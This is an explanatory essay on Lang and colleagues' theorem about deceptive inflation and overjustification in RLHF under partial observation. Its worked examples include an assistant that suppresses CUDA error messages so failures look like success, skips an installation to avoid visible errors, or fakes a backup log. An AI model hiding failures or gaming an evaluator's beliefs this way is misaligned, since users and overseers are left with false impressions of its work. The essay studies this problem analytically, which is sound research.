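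This example depends on how the errors are defined for random observations. The evaluator is wrong every time they see the unreliable log, by +14 when it loads and −6 when it doesn't. These mistakes cancel because the errors are computed from G_obs, which already averages over the observations. If the errors were computed for each observation and then averaged, underestimation would fall from 4.2 to 0 when training selected the alternative, and that drop would count as overjustification.

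The lemma also clarifies what happens with a different reference policy. The authors first considered a definition that allowed any reference policy. According to Emmons, they dropped it because the choice of reference could change the meaning so much that people might easily misuse it. He believed the theorem would fail for an arbitrary reference, and a simple case confirms this. If an assistant makes honest backups worth 10 and the reference makes honest backups worth 5, the evaluator has no error under either policy, so neither failure occurs. But the reference doesn't have to be optimal. By the lemma, one of the two failures must still occur if the reference is truly better than the selected policy and looks worse.

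The diagnosis can still change with the reference policy, as it did when the partial backup replaced the thorough method. Two truly optimal policies may lead to different diagnoses if they have different errors. The theorem guarantees at least one failure relative to each optimal policy that doesn't also maximise apparent value, but the failure may differ between those policies.

### When the best policy also looks best

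The theorem requires that π* isn't optimal under J_obs. An example that isn't from Lang and colleagues' paper shows why. Suppose an assistant can take one of two actions, one truly worth 1 and the other 0. They look the same to the evaluator, who always believes they saw the action worth 1.

| Action | True value J | Apparent value J_obs | Overestimation E⁺ | Underestimation E⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
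| Good action | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Worthless action | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Both actions have the highest apparent value, so naive RLHF counts both as optimal. If training settles on the worthless action, the evaluator overestimates it by 1 and loses 1 in true value. Yet this is neither deceptive inflation, since the worthless action's apparent value is no higher than the good action's, nor overjustification, since the underestimation error hasn't fallen.

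Theorem 4.5 excludes this case because the good action is also optimal under J_obs. Theorem D.3, the version in the paper's appendix, omits the condition and is false as stated. Its proof shows only that π_obs looks at least as good as π*, but the lemma and the definition of deceptive inflation both require it to look strictly better. Li and colleagues' inequality does cover the example. The evaluation error rises by 1, which equals the regret.

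Such ties need not be rare. Suppose an assistant could either make a backup that always works or do nothing and write the same line in the log. If the user sees only the log, the real and fake backups look equally good, and the theorem doesn't rule out that the assistant fakes the backup without committing either failure as defined. But if the real backup sometimes fails and the log records the failures, the fake looks better on average, and choosing it is deceptive inflation. The theorem covers this kind of fakery only when honest work looks worse to the evaluator.

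In the extreme case, the evaluator is completely blind. Emmons mentioned a robot that goes into a room without a camera, where people can't see what it does. If it also leaves no trace outside the room, every policy looks equally good. All the truly optimal policies are then optimal under J_obs too, so the theorem doesn't apply to any of them. If the robot can come out and show its owner a clean porcelain plate, the policies no longer look the same. Carrying the plate out could then be overjustification, because the robot might drop it.

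Naive RLHF gives no reason to prefer either of two tied policies, so what the assistant does depends on things outside the theorem, such as its behaviour before training. Changing "higher apparent value" to "apparent value at least as high" in the definition of deceptive inflation could repair the appendix theorem. The fake backup would then count as deceptive inflation. But the definition would also cover policies that gain nothing from the evaluator's mistake, which would make the word "deceptive" harder to defend.

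### Whether the word "deception" fits

The first version of Lang and colleagues' paper called this failure "deception", and the later version calls it "deceptive inflation". Neither definition requires the system to intend anything, or even to represent what the evaluator believes.

Emmons told Filan that the definition is a mathematical form of one that Park, Goldstein and colleagues had proposed in plain English. They defined deception as causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. Higher overestimation error represents the false beliefs, and higher apparent value represents the outcome the system pursues, which is for the evaluator to think well of it.

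Lang and colleagues cite a narrower definition of deception that includes intention. Ward, Belardinelli and colleagues proposed it in 2023 using structural causal games, a formal model of how several agents' decisions affect one another and the world. Calling a system deceptive under this definition requires knowing why it behaves as it does, and the two error measures can't show this.

Emmons said that he and his co-authors had deliberately left the system's internal processes out of their definition of deception. They had in mind a system that tries many behaviours by trial and error, with training keeping those that mislead the evaluator into giving better scores. They call the result deception whether or not the system has any concept of the evaluator's mind. One argument for this usage is that the evaluator is equally misinformed either way. Another is that someone who knows the true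 and apparent returns can check whether a system meets the definition without looking inside it.

Filan asked about tying the definition to the evaluator's actual beliefs, since whether a policy counts as deceptive can then depend on how badly the evaluator reasons. Emmons gave the example of a robot that harmlessly opens the refrigerator door, from which its owner somehow concludes that it has cleaned the whole house. He said that the definition fits ordinary usage best when the policy results from optimisation. Training won't select for opening the refrigerator unless people reward it. If the owner's mistake leads them to reward it, training will reinforce the behaviour that exploits the mistake.

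The fast backup method is a harder case for this defence. Training selects it because the log looks good, and it meets both conditions of the definition. But the assistant doesn't suppress an error or write anything false. "Backup finished" is literally true, and the same line appears after both usable and corrupt backups. The only change is how often the files behind that line are corrupt. By Park and colleagues' standard, as Emmons interprets it, this can still count as deception, but a definition based on intention would require more evidence.

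In other ways the definition is narrower than the ordinary word "deception". An assistant that hides its successes so that people will expect less of it is deceiving them, but it raises underestimation error, which isn't deceptive inflation. The definition also excludes an assistant that misleads people about something with no effect on the return. "Deceptive inflation" is the more accurate name because the definition concerns only beliefs that are too favourable.

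Filan raised two further differences from ordinary usage that the reference policy creates. If even the truly optimal policy causes people to overestimate its results, another policy can mislead them to a lesser degree without exhibiting deceptive inflation. And if the optimal policy teaches people a great deal as a by-product, a policy that teaches them less can count as deceptive. Emmons acknowledged that a different reference might make sense in the second case, such as a helpful policy that hasn't learned to explain so much.

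Lang and colleagues also distinguish their result from *deceptive alignment*, a hypothetical scenario introduced by Hubinger and colleagues in 2019, in which a system makes people believe that it shares their goals while it plans a later takeover. Deceptive inflation does not require such a plan. Finding it in a trained system would show that the system's behaviour makes its results look better than they are, but would not show whether the system has any goal beyond the behaviour that training rewarded.

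## Two worked examples: a hidden error and an unwanted log

Lang and colleagues apply their theorem to two deliberately simple installation tasks, small enough to check every number by hand. In Example A, an assistant can hide a failed installation. In Example B, it can prove that an installation succeeded, but only by producing a long log that the user doesn't want. The researchers expect the same effect in larger systems, where a log may run to thousands of lines.

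### Example A: suppressing the error message

In Example A, the task with the graphics drivers and CUDA, the assistant has four possible actions: install the drivers, install CUDA with normal logging, install CUDA with `2> /dev/null` added to the command, or stop. This addition suppresses only error messages, so a successful installation puts the same line in the log either way. Both CUDA commands succeed with probability p if the drivers are installed and always fail otherwise.

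| State | Reward | Line in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | none |
| Drivers installed | 1 | "drivers installed" |
| CUDA installed, normal logging | 10 | "CUDA installed" |
| CUDA installed, errors suppressed | 10 | "CUDA installed" |
| CUDA failed, error visible | −5 | "CUDA failed" |
| CUDA failed, error suppressed | −5 − r | none |
| End | 0 | none |

The penalty r ≥ 0 measures how much worse a failure is for the user when the assistant conceals it.

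An episode can follow eight trajectories, and six of them form pairs that look identical in the log.

- After the drivers, the log falls silent. Either the assistant stopped, for a return of 1, or it tried CUDA, failed and hid the error, for a return of 1 − 5 − r = −4 − r.
- The log is completely empty. Either the assistant did nothing (0), or it tried CUDA without the drivers and hid the error (−5 − r).
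- The log reports both installations. The assistant may or may not have been suppressing errors, but there were none to suppress, and the return is 11 in both cases.

The user's belief doesn't affect the apparent return of the two successes, since both have the same return. For the silent logs, the apparent return depends on the user's suspicion, p_H, the probability they give to a hidden failure. A hidden failure has a return 5 + r lower than stopping, so suspicion lowers the apparent return of a silent log by p_H(5 + r). A log that falls silent after the drivers therefore has an apparent return of 1 − p_H(5 + r). Lang and colleagues use the same p_H for the completely empty log to keep the algebra short.

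The remaining two trajectories end in a visible CUDA failure, with or without the drivers. The user judges both correctly, at −4 and −5.

Averaging over success and failure gives the values of the six policies worth considering.

| Policy | True value J | Apparent value J_obs | Overestimation E⁺ | Underestimation E⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | −p_H(5 + r) | 0 | p_H(5 + r) |
| No drivers, CUDA with normal logging | −5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
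| No drivers, CUDA with errors suppressed | −5 − r | −p_H(5 + r) | (1 − p_H)(5 + r) | 0 |
| Drivers, then stop | 1 | 1 − p_H(5 + r) | 0 | p_H(5 + r) |
| Drivers, then CUDA with normal logging | 15p − 4 | 15p − 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Drivers, then CUDA with errors suppressed | 11p − (1 − p)(4 + r) | 11p + (1 − p)[1 − p_H(5 + r)] | (1 − p)(1 − p_H)(5 + r) | 0 |

If the user is equally suspicious of both silent logs, the three policies without drivers are never the best, either in fact or as they appear to the user. The agent therefore has three choices left once the drivers are in place: stop, log normally or hide errors.

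### How suspicious the user has to be

Suppose the CUDA installation succeeds half the time (p = 0.5), the penalty r is 1, and the user thinks there is a 50% chance of a hidden failure whenever the log shows no output (p_H = 0.5).

| After installing the drivers | J | J_obs | E⁺ | E⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 0 | 3 |
| CUDA with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| CUDA with errors suppressed | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

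Normal logging is actually best, but hiding errors has the highest apparent value, so naive RLHF selects it. Compared with normal logging, hiding errors raises overestimation by 1.5 and apparent value by 1, so it is deceptive inflation. It isn't overjustification, because normal logging leaves no underestimation to reduce.

In a post about the paper, Leon Lang describes J_obs as the average return of the trajectories that the evaluator believes in, weighted by how strongly they believe in each on average. Under the hiding policy, half the episodes end in success and half in a hidden failure. The user correctly recognises the successes but divides their belief about the other half equally between "stopped" and "hidden failure". On average, they believe in success with probability 0.5, stopping with probability 0.25 and a hidden failure with probability 0.25, so the apparent value is 0.5 ×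 11 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × (−5) = 4.5. The extra value comes from the user's belief in stopping, which never happens under this policy.

Hiding and normal logging differ only when the installation fails. A visible failure has a return of −4, which the user judges correctly, while a hidden one looks worth 1 − p_H(5 + r). Hiding errors therefore has the higher apparent value when

1 − p_H(5 + r) > −4, which is the same as p_H < 5/(5 + r).

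Above this threshold, normal logging looks better. With r = 1 the threshold is 5/6, or about 83%, so a user who gives even odds to a hidden failure is far too trusting to prefer normal logging. The threshold doesn't depend on the chance of success or the reward for a working CUDA installation, because both policies give the user the same log when the installation succeeds.

The threshold falls as the penalty r rises, from 50% at r = 5 to 10% at r = 45, because a user who strongly dislikes concealment marks down a silent log even on slight suspicion. It approaches 100% as r approaches zero. At r = 0 the user doesn't mind concealment, so hiding errors is as good as normal logging. A user who isn't certain that a silent log hides an error would still score hiding higher. Hiding would then be deceptive inflation with no loss of true value. The theorem wouldn't apply, because the selected policy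 is truly optimal.

A penalty in the user's own values protects them only to the extent that they suspect it applies. Hiding errors lowers true value by (1 − p)r compared with normal logging, which is only 0.5 in the example. But a user with p_H = 0.1 would still reward hiding at r = 44, where the true loss would be 22, because they would value the silent log at −3.9 and the visible failure at −4.

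To reach a suspicion of 5/6, the user must already strongly expect the assistant to hide errors. Lang and colleagues describe an evaluator who starts with probabilities for the policies the assistant might be following and updates them by Bayes' rule. Suppose this user considers just two explanations for a log that ends after the drivers: the assistant's policy is to stop there, or it is to hide errors. Stopping always produces such a log, while hiding produces it only when CUDA fails, which has probability 1 − p. The odds of a hidden failure are therefore the prior odds of hiding against stopping, multiplied by 1 − p. For p_H to exceed the threshold, the user's prior odds must exceed 5/(r(1 − p)), which is 10 in the example, so the user would have to think hiding more than ten times as likely as stopping before looking at the log.

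### Attempting a hopeless installation

More suspicion solves the problem when trying CUDA is worthwhile, but causes a different failure when it isn't. Suppose the installation succeeds only 10% of the time and the user is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure (p = 0.1, p_H = 0.9), with r still 1.

| After installing the drivers | J | J_obs | E⁺ | E⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −4.4 | 0 | 5.4 |
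| CUDA with normal logging | −2.5 | −2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| CUDA with errors suppressed | −3.4 | −2.86 | 0.54 | 0 |

The assistant should stop after installing the drivers, but naive RLHF selects installing CUDA with normal logging, even though nine attempts in ten end in a visible error. Stopping leaves a silent log, which this user takes as a sign of a hidden failure worth −5. A visible failure is worth −4, and the user recognizes it as such. Attempting CUDA lowers underestimation from 5.4 to 0 because the log shows the user what happened, but it also lowers true value by 3.5, so this is overjustification.

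Reducing the suspicion doesn't help. If p_H drops to 0.5, the apparent values become −2 for stopping, −2.5 for normal logging and −0.7 for hiding errors, so training selects hiding and the loss of true value grows to 4.4. Lang and colleagues present this policy as deceptive inflation. It also meets their definition of overjustification here, because the user underestimates the value of stopping by 3 and doesn't underestimate the value of hiding.

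Naive RLHF never chooses to stop, whatever the value of p_H. When CUDA fails, stopping and hiding errors leave the same log, so they look equally good. When CUDA succeeds, hiding errors looks worth 11, while stopping never looks worth more than 1. Hiding errors therefore has the higher apparent value whenever p is above zero, even though stopping is truly best whenever p is below 1/3. In that range, p_H determines only which wrong policy training selects: hiding errors when p_H is below 5/(5 + r), and a visible attempt when it is above.

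An accurate belief doesn't solve the problem either. If the assistant followed the best policy and always stopped after the drivers, a user who knew this would have p_H = 0. At p = 0.1, they would value stopping correctly at 1 but hiding errors at 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 1 = 2, because their belief is accurate for the best policy but not for the policy that hides errors.

The result here also depends on using one value of p_H for both kinds of silent log. Lang and colleagues say that unequal values bring no fundamentally different behaviour, but the difference can change which policy training favours. Suppose the user remains 90% suspicious when the log shows nothing after the driver installation, but is only 30% suspicious of a completely empty log. Doing nothing then looks worth −0.3 × 6 = −1.8, which is better than the −2.5 for a visible attempt. Training would favour an assistant that doesn't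 even install the drivers. Running the CUDA command without the drivers and suppressing the error would look equally good, although its true value is −6 and the true value of doing nothing is 0.

### Example B: a log the user doesn't want

Here the assistant installs Python and may then add NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. The usual command for installing NumPy writes to the log only if something goes wrong. If the assistant adds the `--verbose` option, the command also logs what it is doing. This output proves that the installation succeeded, but the user would rather not see all this text.

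Once Python is installed, the assistant can install NumPy quietly, install it verbosely or skip it. An installation succeeds with probability p. The reward is 5 for a quiet success, 5 − r for a verbose success and −1 for a failure, where r > 0 is now the penalty for showing the user an unwanted log. The reward for installing Python is the same under all three policies, so the values below omit it.

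Only a quiet success and a skipped installation produce the same log, which confirms Python and shows nothing after that. The user's optimism, p_D, is the probability they give to a quiet success when they see this log, so they expect a return of 5p_D.

| After installing Python | J | J_obs | E⁺ | E⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install NumPy quietly | 6p − 1 | 5p × p_D − (1 − p) | 0 | 5p(1 − p_D) |
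| Install NumPy verbosely | (6 − r)p − 1 | (6 − r)p − 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Skip NumPy | 0 | 5p_D | 5p_D | 0 |

If the chance of success is one half and r = 1, the best policy is to install NumPy quietly, which has a true value of 2. The policy that training selects depends on how optimistic the user is.

| After installing Python | J | J_obs at p_D = 0.9 | J_obs at p_D = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install NumPy quietly | 2 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
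| Install NumPy verbosely | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Skip NumPy | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

With the optimistic user, the assistant learns to skip NumPy. The user takes the silence as a probable success, and the assistant avoids the risk of a visible error. Overestimation rises from 0 to 4.5, so this is deceptive inflation. Lang and colleagues mention only that failure when they describe the example, but their experimental results correctly list overjustification as well. Underestimation falls from 0.25 to 0 because the user slightly doubted quiet successes, which no longer occur. True value falls from 2 to 0.

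With the doubtful user, the assistant learns to log verbosely. This lowers true value by 0.5 but proves successes that the user would otherwise mostly disbelieve. Underestimation falls from 2.25 to 0 and the user overestimates nothing, so this is overjustification alone. It also fits the ordinary meaning of "overjustification" better than skipping does, because the assistant provides extra information that leaves the user worse off.

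Training switches between these two policies where their apparent values are equal:

5p_D = (6 − r)p − 1, or p_D = [(6 − r)p − 1]/5.

At p = 0.5 and r = 1, the threshold for p_D is (2.5 − 1)/5 = 0.3. The assistant skips NumPy when p_D is above the threshold and installs it verbosely when p_D is below. A stronger dislike of verbose logs lowers the threshold. For a user with p_D = 0.1, the assistant installs NumPy verbosely until r reaches 3, where both policies look worth 0.5. Above that, it stops installing NumPy altogether, even though the user only wanted a shorter log.

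### Why no degree of optimism works

The quiet installation never has the highest apparent value. When it succeeds, it leaves the same log as skipping. When it fails, the user sees an error worth −1, while skipping still leaves the silent log, which can't look worth less than 0. Subtracting the two apparent values gives

J_obs(skip) − J_obs(quiet) = (1 − p)(1 + 5p_D),

which is positive for every p_D as long as the installation can fail. The structure is that of Example A turned round. Suppressing errors makes successes visible and failures silent, so hiding always looks better than stopping. Quiet installation makes failures visible and successes silent, so it always looks worse than skipping.

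Naive RLHF therefore chooses wrongly at every level of optimism when p is between 1/6 and 1, where the quiet installation is truly best but can fail. Below 1/6, the quiet installation's value, 6p − 1, is negative, so the assistant should skip NumPy. Training does select skipping in this case, because the verbose installation also has a negative value. Lang and colleagues restrict the example to values of p high enough for the quiet installation to be best.

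At p = 1 the quiet installation never fails, so it leaves the same log as skipping. If the user is optimistic enough, the two policies tie for the highest apparent value, and the theorem doesn't apply.

Accurate beliefs don't fix the problem here either. Under the best policy, a silent log always means that NumPy is installed, because any failure would have left an error. A user who knew this would have p_D = 1, and skipping would then appear to be worth 5, its highest possible apparent value.

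Learning from experience could take the user from one failure to the other. Suppose they inspect the computer after training has selected skipping. They find that NumPy is missing when the log is silent, lower p_D to near zero and give a new round of comparisons. At p = 0.5 and r = 1, training then selects verbose logging. Silent logs no longer occur, so the user has no chance to learn that a quiet installation would serve them better. A similar sequence in Example A would end well if p were above 1/3, because a user who had caught the assistant hiding errors would become suspicious enough for normal logging to win. Below 1/3, it would end in hopeless attempts to install CUDA. Lang and colleagues' model doesn't include these changes in belief, because it keeps the evaluator's belief fixed during training.

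### Simulated training

Lang and colleagues also ran the training process with a synthetic evaluator whose choices follow the formula exactly. They gave each state an adjustable reward and used logistic regression to fit these rewards to the evaluator's choice probabilities. Example A's eight trajectories make 28 distinct pairs. The training data contained each pair 13.5 times on average, and the learner went through the data 300 times, making 113,400 updates. They then found the best policy for the learned rewards using value iteration, which computes each state's value from the values of the states that can follow it. They repeated the procedure ten times in each setting.

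With r = 1, every run of naive RLHF selected the policy that the calculations above predict. The table compares each selected policy with the truly best one.

| Setting | Selected policy | Rise in E⁺ | Fall in E⁻ | Gain in J_obs | Loss of J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: p = 0.5, p_H = 0.5 | Hide errors | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A: p = 0.1, p_H = 0.9 | Try CUDA with normal logging | 0 | 5.4 | 1.9 | 3.5 |
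| B: p = 0.5, p_D = 0.9 | Skip NumPy | 4.5 | 0.25 | 2.75 | 2 |
| B: p = 0.5, p_D = 0.1 | Install NumPy verbosely | 0 | 2.25 | 1.75 | 0.5 |

In every row, the two changes in error have the same total as the two changes in value, as the equation behind the theorem requires. The size of the errors is a poor measure of the harm. In the last row, underestimation falls by 2.25 but the loss in value is only 0.5, because most of the change comes from the policy looking better to the evaluator.

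The researchers then held p at 0.5 and varied the penalty and the evaluator's belief together to see where the selected policy changes. In Example A, the policy changed exactly at the predicted threshold of 5/(5 + r). In Example B, where the predicted threshold is 0.4 − 0.1r, the results matched the prediction except in four combinations of penalty and belief, where the learner chose verbose logging instead of the predicted skipping.

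A likely cause is that the learner could assign only one reward to each state, while the theory lets it fit any return function. This restriction does no harm in Example A. With p_H = 0.5 and r = 1, the following rewards reproduce all eight apparent returns, apart from a constant of 3:

- drivers installed: 1
- CUDA installed, either way: 13
- CUDA failed, error visible: −2
- CUDA failed, error suppressed: 0
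- start and end: 0

A hidden failure gets the same reward as a finished installation, although the user would rate it −6 if they could see it. With p_H = 0.9, the fitted reward for a visible failure is +0.4. The learner has inferred from a suspicious user's choices that failing visibly is better than stopping, so it attempts installations that are unlikely to succeed.

If an attempt to install NumPy without Python fails in Example B, as the corresponding attempt does in Example A, one reward per state can't reproduce the apparent returns. Before Python is installed, a visible failure looks 1 worse than doing nothing. After Python is installed, a visible failure looks 1 + 5p_D worse than stopping, because the user may take the silence for a success. With fixed rewards for "failed" and "end", these two gaps must be equal. A compromise that spreads the mismatch across the trajectories rates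 skipping too low and a failed installation too high. Both errors favour verbose logging over skipping, and all four exceptions go in that direction.

These runs test whether a standard fitting procedure reaches the policies derived algebraically when the evaluator behaves exactly as the model assumes. The learner received exact choice probabilities instead of estimating them from a limited number of choices. The evaluator's suspicion and optimism were settings in the program, so the runs provide no evidence about how suspicious or optimistic actual users are when a log shows no output.

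## Which of the two failures must occur

The theorem guarantees at least one failure without specifying which, but we can often tell from the identity used in its proof. The rules below follow from that identity in a few lines but don't appear in Lang and colleagues' paper.

As before, let π_obs be the policy that training selects, and π* a truly optimal policy that doesn't look best. Let D be the regret plus the gain in apparent value when π_obs replaces π*. Both parts are positive, so D is too. The identity then reads

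[E⁺(π_obs) − E⁺(π*)] + [E⁻(π*) − E⁻(π_obs)] = D.

Deceptive inflation occurs exactly when overestimation rises (the first bracket is positive), and overjustification occurs exactly when underestimation falls (the second bracket is positive).

Underestimation can't fall below zero, so it can't fall by more than E⁻(π*), the amount by which the evaluator underestimates the best policy. If that amount is smaller than D, overestimation must rise to make up the rest. Overestimation can't start below zero either, so it can't rise by more than E⁺(π_obs). If E⁺(π_obs) is smaller than D, underestimation must fall.

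| Condition | Deceptive inflation | Overjustification |
|---|---|---|
| E⁻(π*) = 0: the evaluator never underestimates the best policy | certain | impossible |
| E⁻(π*) < D | certain | possible |
| E⁺(π_obs) = 0: the evaluator never overestimates the selected policy | impossible | certain |
| E⁺(π_obs) < D | possible | certain |
| Both errors are below D | certain | certain |

The rules also imply that overestimation rises by at least D − E⁻(π*) and that underestimation falls by at least D − E⁺(π_obs).

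### The rules in the four installation settings

| Setting | D | E⁻ of the best policy | E⁺ of the selected policy | What must occur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: p = 0.5, p_H = 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | Inflation only |
| A: p = 0.1, p_H = 0.9 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 0 | Overjustification only |
| B: p = 0.5, p_D = 0.9 | 4.75 | 0.25 | 4.5 | Both |
| B: p = 0.5, p_D = 0.1 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0 | Overjustification only |

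These results agree with the direct calculations. Both errors in the third row are below D because the user is optimistic about a silent log but not certain. If p_D were 1, the user would never underestimate a quiet installation, and skipping NumPy would be only inflation.

In all four settings, the user never overestimates the best policy or underestimates the selected one. The two errors in the table therefore add up to D, and the rules always give a complete answer. With other evaluators, the rules may give no answer, but only if the overestimation of the best policy and the underestimation of the selected policy add up to at least D.

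An example about luck, from Lang and colleagues' appendix, can produce this result. They don't specify the rewards, so the numbers here are illustrative. Half of all episodes start in a bad state worth −10 and half in a good state worth 2, and the evaluator can't tell these states apart. Every episode ends in a recognisable state worth 0. After a bad start, the assistant can go straight to the end or pass through the good state first and collect the extra 2. The detour is better, but it takes an additional step, which reveals that the start was bad. If the assistant goes straight to the end, the evaluator considers the two starts equally likely and expects a return of −4.

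A bad start looks worth −8 with the detour and −4 without it, so training selects the direct route. The regret is 1 and the gain in apparent value is 2, giving a D of 3. The evaluator underestimates every good start by 6, so the best policy's underestimation error is 3. Under the selected policy, the evaluator overestimates every bad start by 6, so that policy's overestimation error is also 3. Because neither error is below D, the rules don't apply.

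The full identity still determines which failure occurs. Good starts look the same under both policies, so underestimation stays at 3 and D equals the rise in overestimation. The only failure is deceptive inflation, because the assistant hides bad luck that it didn't cause. If the two starts are worth 10 and −2 instead, the only failure is overjustification, because training selects a detour that reveals the good luck but lowers the return by 2.

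### Trusting and suspicious evaluators

A completely trusting evaluator assumes that the best trajectory consistent with the observations is the one that happened. They never underestimate a trajectory, so whenever the theorem applies, only deceptive inflation occurs. A completely suspicious evaluator assumes the worst consistent trajectory and never overestimates one, so only overjustification occurs. Between these extremes, either or both failures can occur.

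Example A shows the whole range when the CUDA installation rarely works (p = 0.1, r = 1) and the best policy is to stop after installing the drivers.

| Suspicion p_H | Selected policy | D | E⁻ of stopping | E⁺ of the selected policy | Regret | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Hide errors | 5.4 | 0 | 5.4 | 4.4 | Inflation |
| 0.5 | Hide errors | 5.7 | 3 | 2.7 | 4.4 | Both |
| 0.9 | Log normally | 5.4 | 5.4 | 0 | 3.5 | Overjustification |
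| 1 | Log normally | 6 | 6 | 0 | 3.5 | Overjustification |

Suspicion eventually removes the gain from hiding but never makes stopping look best. It lowers the apparent value of stopping, the honest policy, more than that of hiding. When p_H rises by 0.1, the apparent value of stopping falls by 0.6, because stopping always leaves the silent log. The apparent value of hiding falls by only 0.54, because one attempt in ten succeeds and leaves a different log.

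When the installation succeeds half the time, enough suspicion does lead to the best policy, because normal logging never produces a silent log, which the user would mark down. Suspicion therefore works well if good behaviour leaves evidence that bad behaviour couldn't, but it can backfire if the two look the same.

Filan explained overjustification similarly. An evaluator who thinks hidden wrongdoing is possible gives the system a reason to prove its innocence, even when doing so has downsides. Emmons agreed that this could be seen as a tax on caution. He also called overjustification a counterbalance within RLHF, since the training that rewards a system for hiding its failures also rewards it for revealing its successes.

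He gave a second reason why a system may have to put some effort into showing people the parts of the environment they can't see. It may not know at first what people want there, and they may not be able to give it correct feedback until they have seen what is there.

In the installation examples, suspicion loses less than trust. With r = 1, the more trusting users lose 0.5, 4.4 and 2 in the three situations, while the more suspicious ones lose 0, 3.5 and 0.5. But suspicion can also lose more. Suppose a full backup is worth 10 if usable and 0 if corrupt, a partial backup is worth 5, and only one full backup in a hundred is corrupt. All full backups produce the same log. A completely trusting user values every full backup at 10, so training selects the full backup, which is the best choice. A completely suspicious user values it at 0 and gets the partial backup, losing 4.9 on average.

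In return, the suspicious user is guaranteed never to overestimate a policy, so the selected policy is worth at least as much as it appears to be. Their loss also can't exceed the amount by which they underestimate the best policy, which is 9.9 here. A completely trusting evaluator's loss is limited instead by how much they overestimate the selected policy, which depends on how misleading the available policies are.

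### Choosing how suspicious to be

Emmons told Filan that he and his co-authors had thought about a game in which the evaluator strategically chooses a rule for turning observations into beliefs, and the system then responds with the policy that looks best under that rule. The right rule could lead to a better outcome than the evaluator's sincere beliefs would. Filan suggested that someone who minds overjustification less than deception might want to be a little paranoid.

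He also pointed out that an evaluator may struggle to hold accurate beliefs about the system, because those beliefs affect what training produces. An evaluator who thinks there is an 80% chance of deception may get a system that overjustifies, while one who puts the chance at 1% may get a system that deceives. The evaluator's belief is accurate only if training with that belief produces the system it describes.

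In both installation examples, only the suspicious belief passes this test. If the user trusts silent logs, the resulting assistant produces them in cases where that trust turns out to be wrong. An assistant trained by a suspicious user stops producing silent logs, so nothing contradicts the suspicion, even where it leads to hopeless installations or unwanted output.

### What the rules require and leave out

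Calculating D requires knowing the true value of the best policy, and calculating E⁻(π*) requires knowing how the evaluator would judge that policy's trajectories. An evaluator who knew both would have little need for RLHF, so the rules are mainly useful for analysing fully specified models, such as the installation tasks.

The error E⁺(π_obs) is easier to measure because π_obs already exists. An auditor with access to complete trajectories could sample the trained system's behaviour and compare the evaluator's estimates with the true returns. If the evaluator never overestimates any trajectory the system can produce, deceptive inflation is impossible, whatever the best policy is. A limited sample can only show that overestimation is likely absent, since it might miss rare trajectories. Even a complete absence of overestimation would not prove that overjustification has occurred, because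 the system might be optimal.

A developer cannot rule out overjustification as directly, because doing so depends on how the evaluator would misjudge a policy that may never have run. A developer who knows of a policy that is truly better but looks worse to the evaluator can calculate D from that policy instead of π*, but the rules then identify a failure relative to that policy, not the true optimum.

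Neither error measures regret. Lang and colleagues show this with an assistant that chooses among four options, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. The evaluator can't distinguish *a* from *b*, or *c* from *d*, and considers the two options in each pair equally likely. The table gives illustrative rewards that fit three of their cases. In the first two, attempting *d* leads to *b* one time in ten. In the third, attempting *a* leads to *d* half the time.

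| Case | Rewards of *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* | Best choice | Selected choice | Its E⁺ | Its E⁻ | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, −20, 4, 2 | *a* | *c* | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 10, −20, 4, 12 | *a* | *c* | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| 3 | 10, 6, 1, 0 | *b* | *b* | 2 | 0 | 0 |

In case 1, the selected choice is better than it looks, but the evaluator still loses 6 because they can't reward *a*, which looks the same as the disastrous *b*. In case 3, the selected choice looks better than it is but is still the best one available.

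The first two cases differ only in the reward of *d*, which the assistant doesn't choose in either. Raising that reward from 2 to 12 makes *c* look better, because the evaluator thinks it might be *d*, which is now more valuable. D rises from 14 to 19, while the evaluator's underestimation of *a* stays at 15. The diagnosis therefore changes from overjustification alone to both failures, even though the assistant still chooses *c* and the regret is still 6.

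## Which environments and which evaluators meet the theorem's conditions

The theorem applies only when naive RLHF selects a policy that isn't truly optimal. Incomplete observations don't always lead to this, because an evaluator can misjudge much of what a system does and still give the best policy the highest reward.

The evaluation error Δ, the difference between apparent and true value, shows why. An inferior policy π looks better than an optimal policy π* exactly when

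Δ(π) − Δ(π*) > J(π*) − J(π).

The evaluator must overestimate the inferior policy, relative to the better one, by more than the difference in their true values. In Example A, with even odds of success and r = 1, hiding errors is worth only 0.5 less than normal logging, so a small overestimate is enough for the evaluator to rate it higher.

### Errors that do no harm

Every policy's evaluation error is zero if each trajectory produces a different sequence of observations and the evaluator identifies the trajectory correctly. The second condition is needed because an evaluator might mistake a serious warning for a routine message, even though the two look different. Individual states can look alike as long as the sequences differ. For example, if downloading and waiting both leave a blank screen, but downloading takes two steps and waiting takes one, an evaluator who knows this can still tell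 the trajectories apart.

The error is also zero if trajectories that look alike have equal returns, provided the evaluator considers only trajectories that fit the observations. In Example A, the two successful CUDA installations look alike and have equal returns.

Even large evaluation errors can be harmless. Suppose that, for every trajectory, an evaluator gives half their belief to what the log shows and half to the same general guess, which has a return of 2. Returns of 10, 5 and 0 then look like 6, 3.5 and 1. Every policy's apparent value is half its true value plus 1, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

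As the cases with four options showed, the evaluator's error in rating the selected policy doesn't reveal whether the evaluator has lost anything. Lang and colleagues add a fourth case, in which the evaluator underrates the selected choice and loses nothing. As before, *a* looks like *b*, and *c* looks like *d*. Let their rewards be 10, 6, 1 and 0 respectively, and suppose an attempt at *b* sometimes leads to *d*. The evaluator considers *a* and *b* equally likely, so both look worth 8. Training selects *a* because it reaches one of these two states more reliably. This is the best choice, although the evaluator underrates it by 2.

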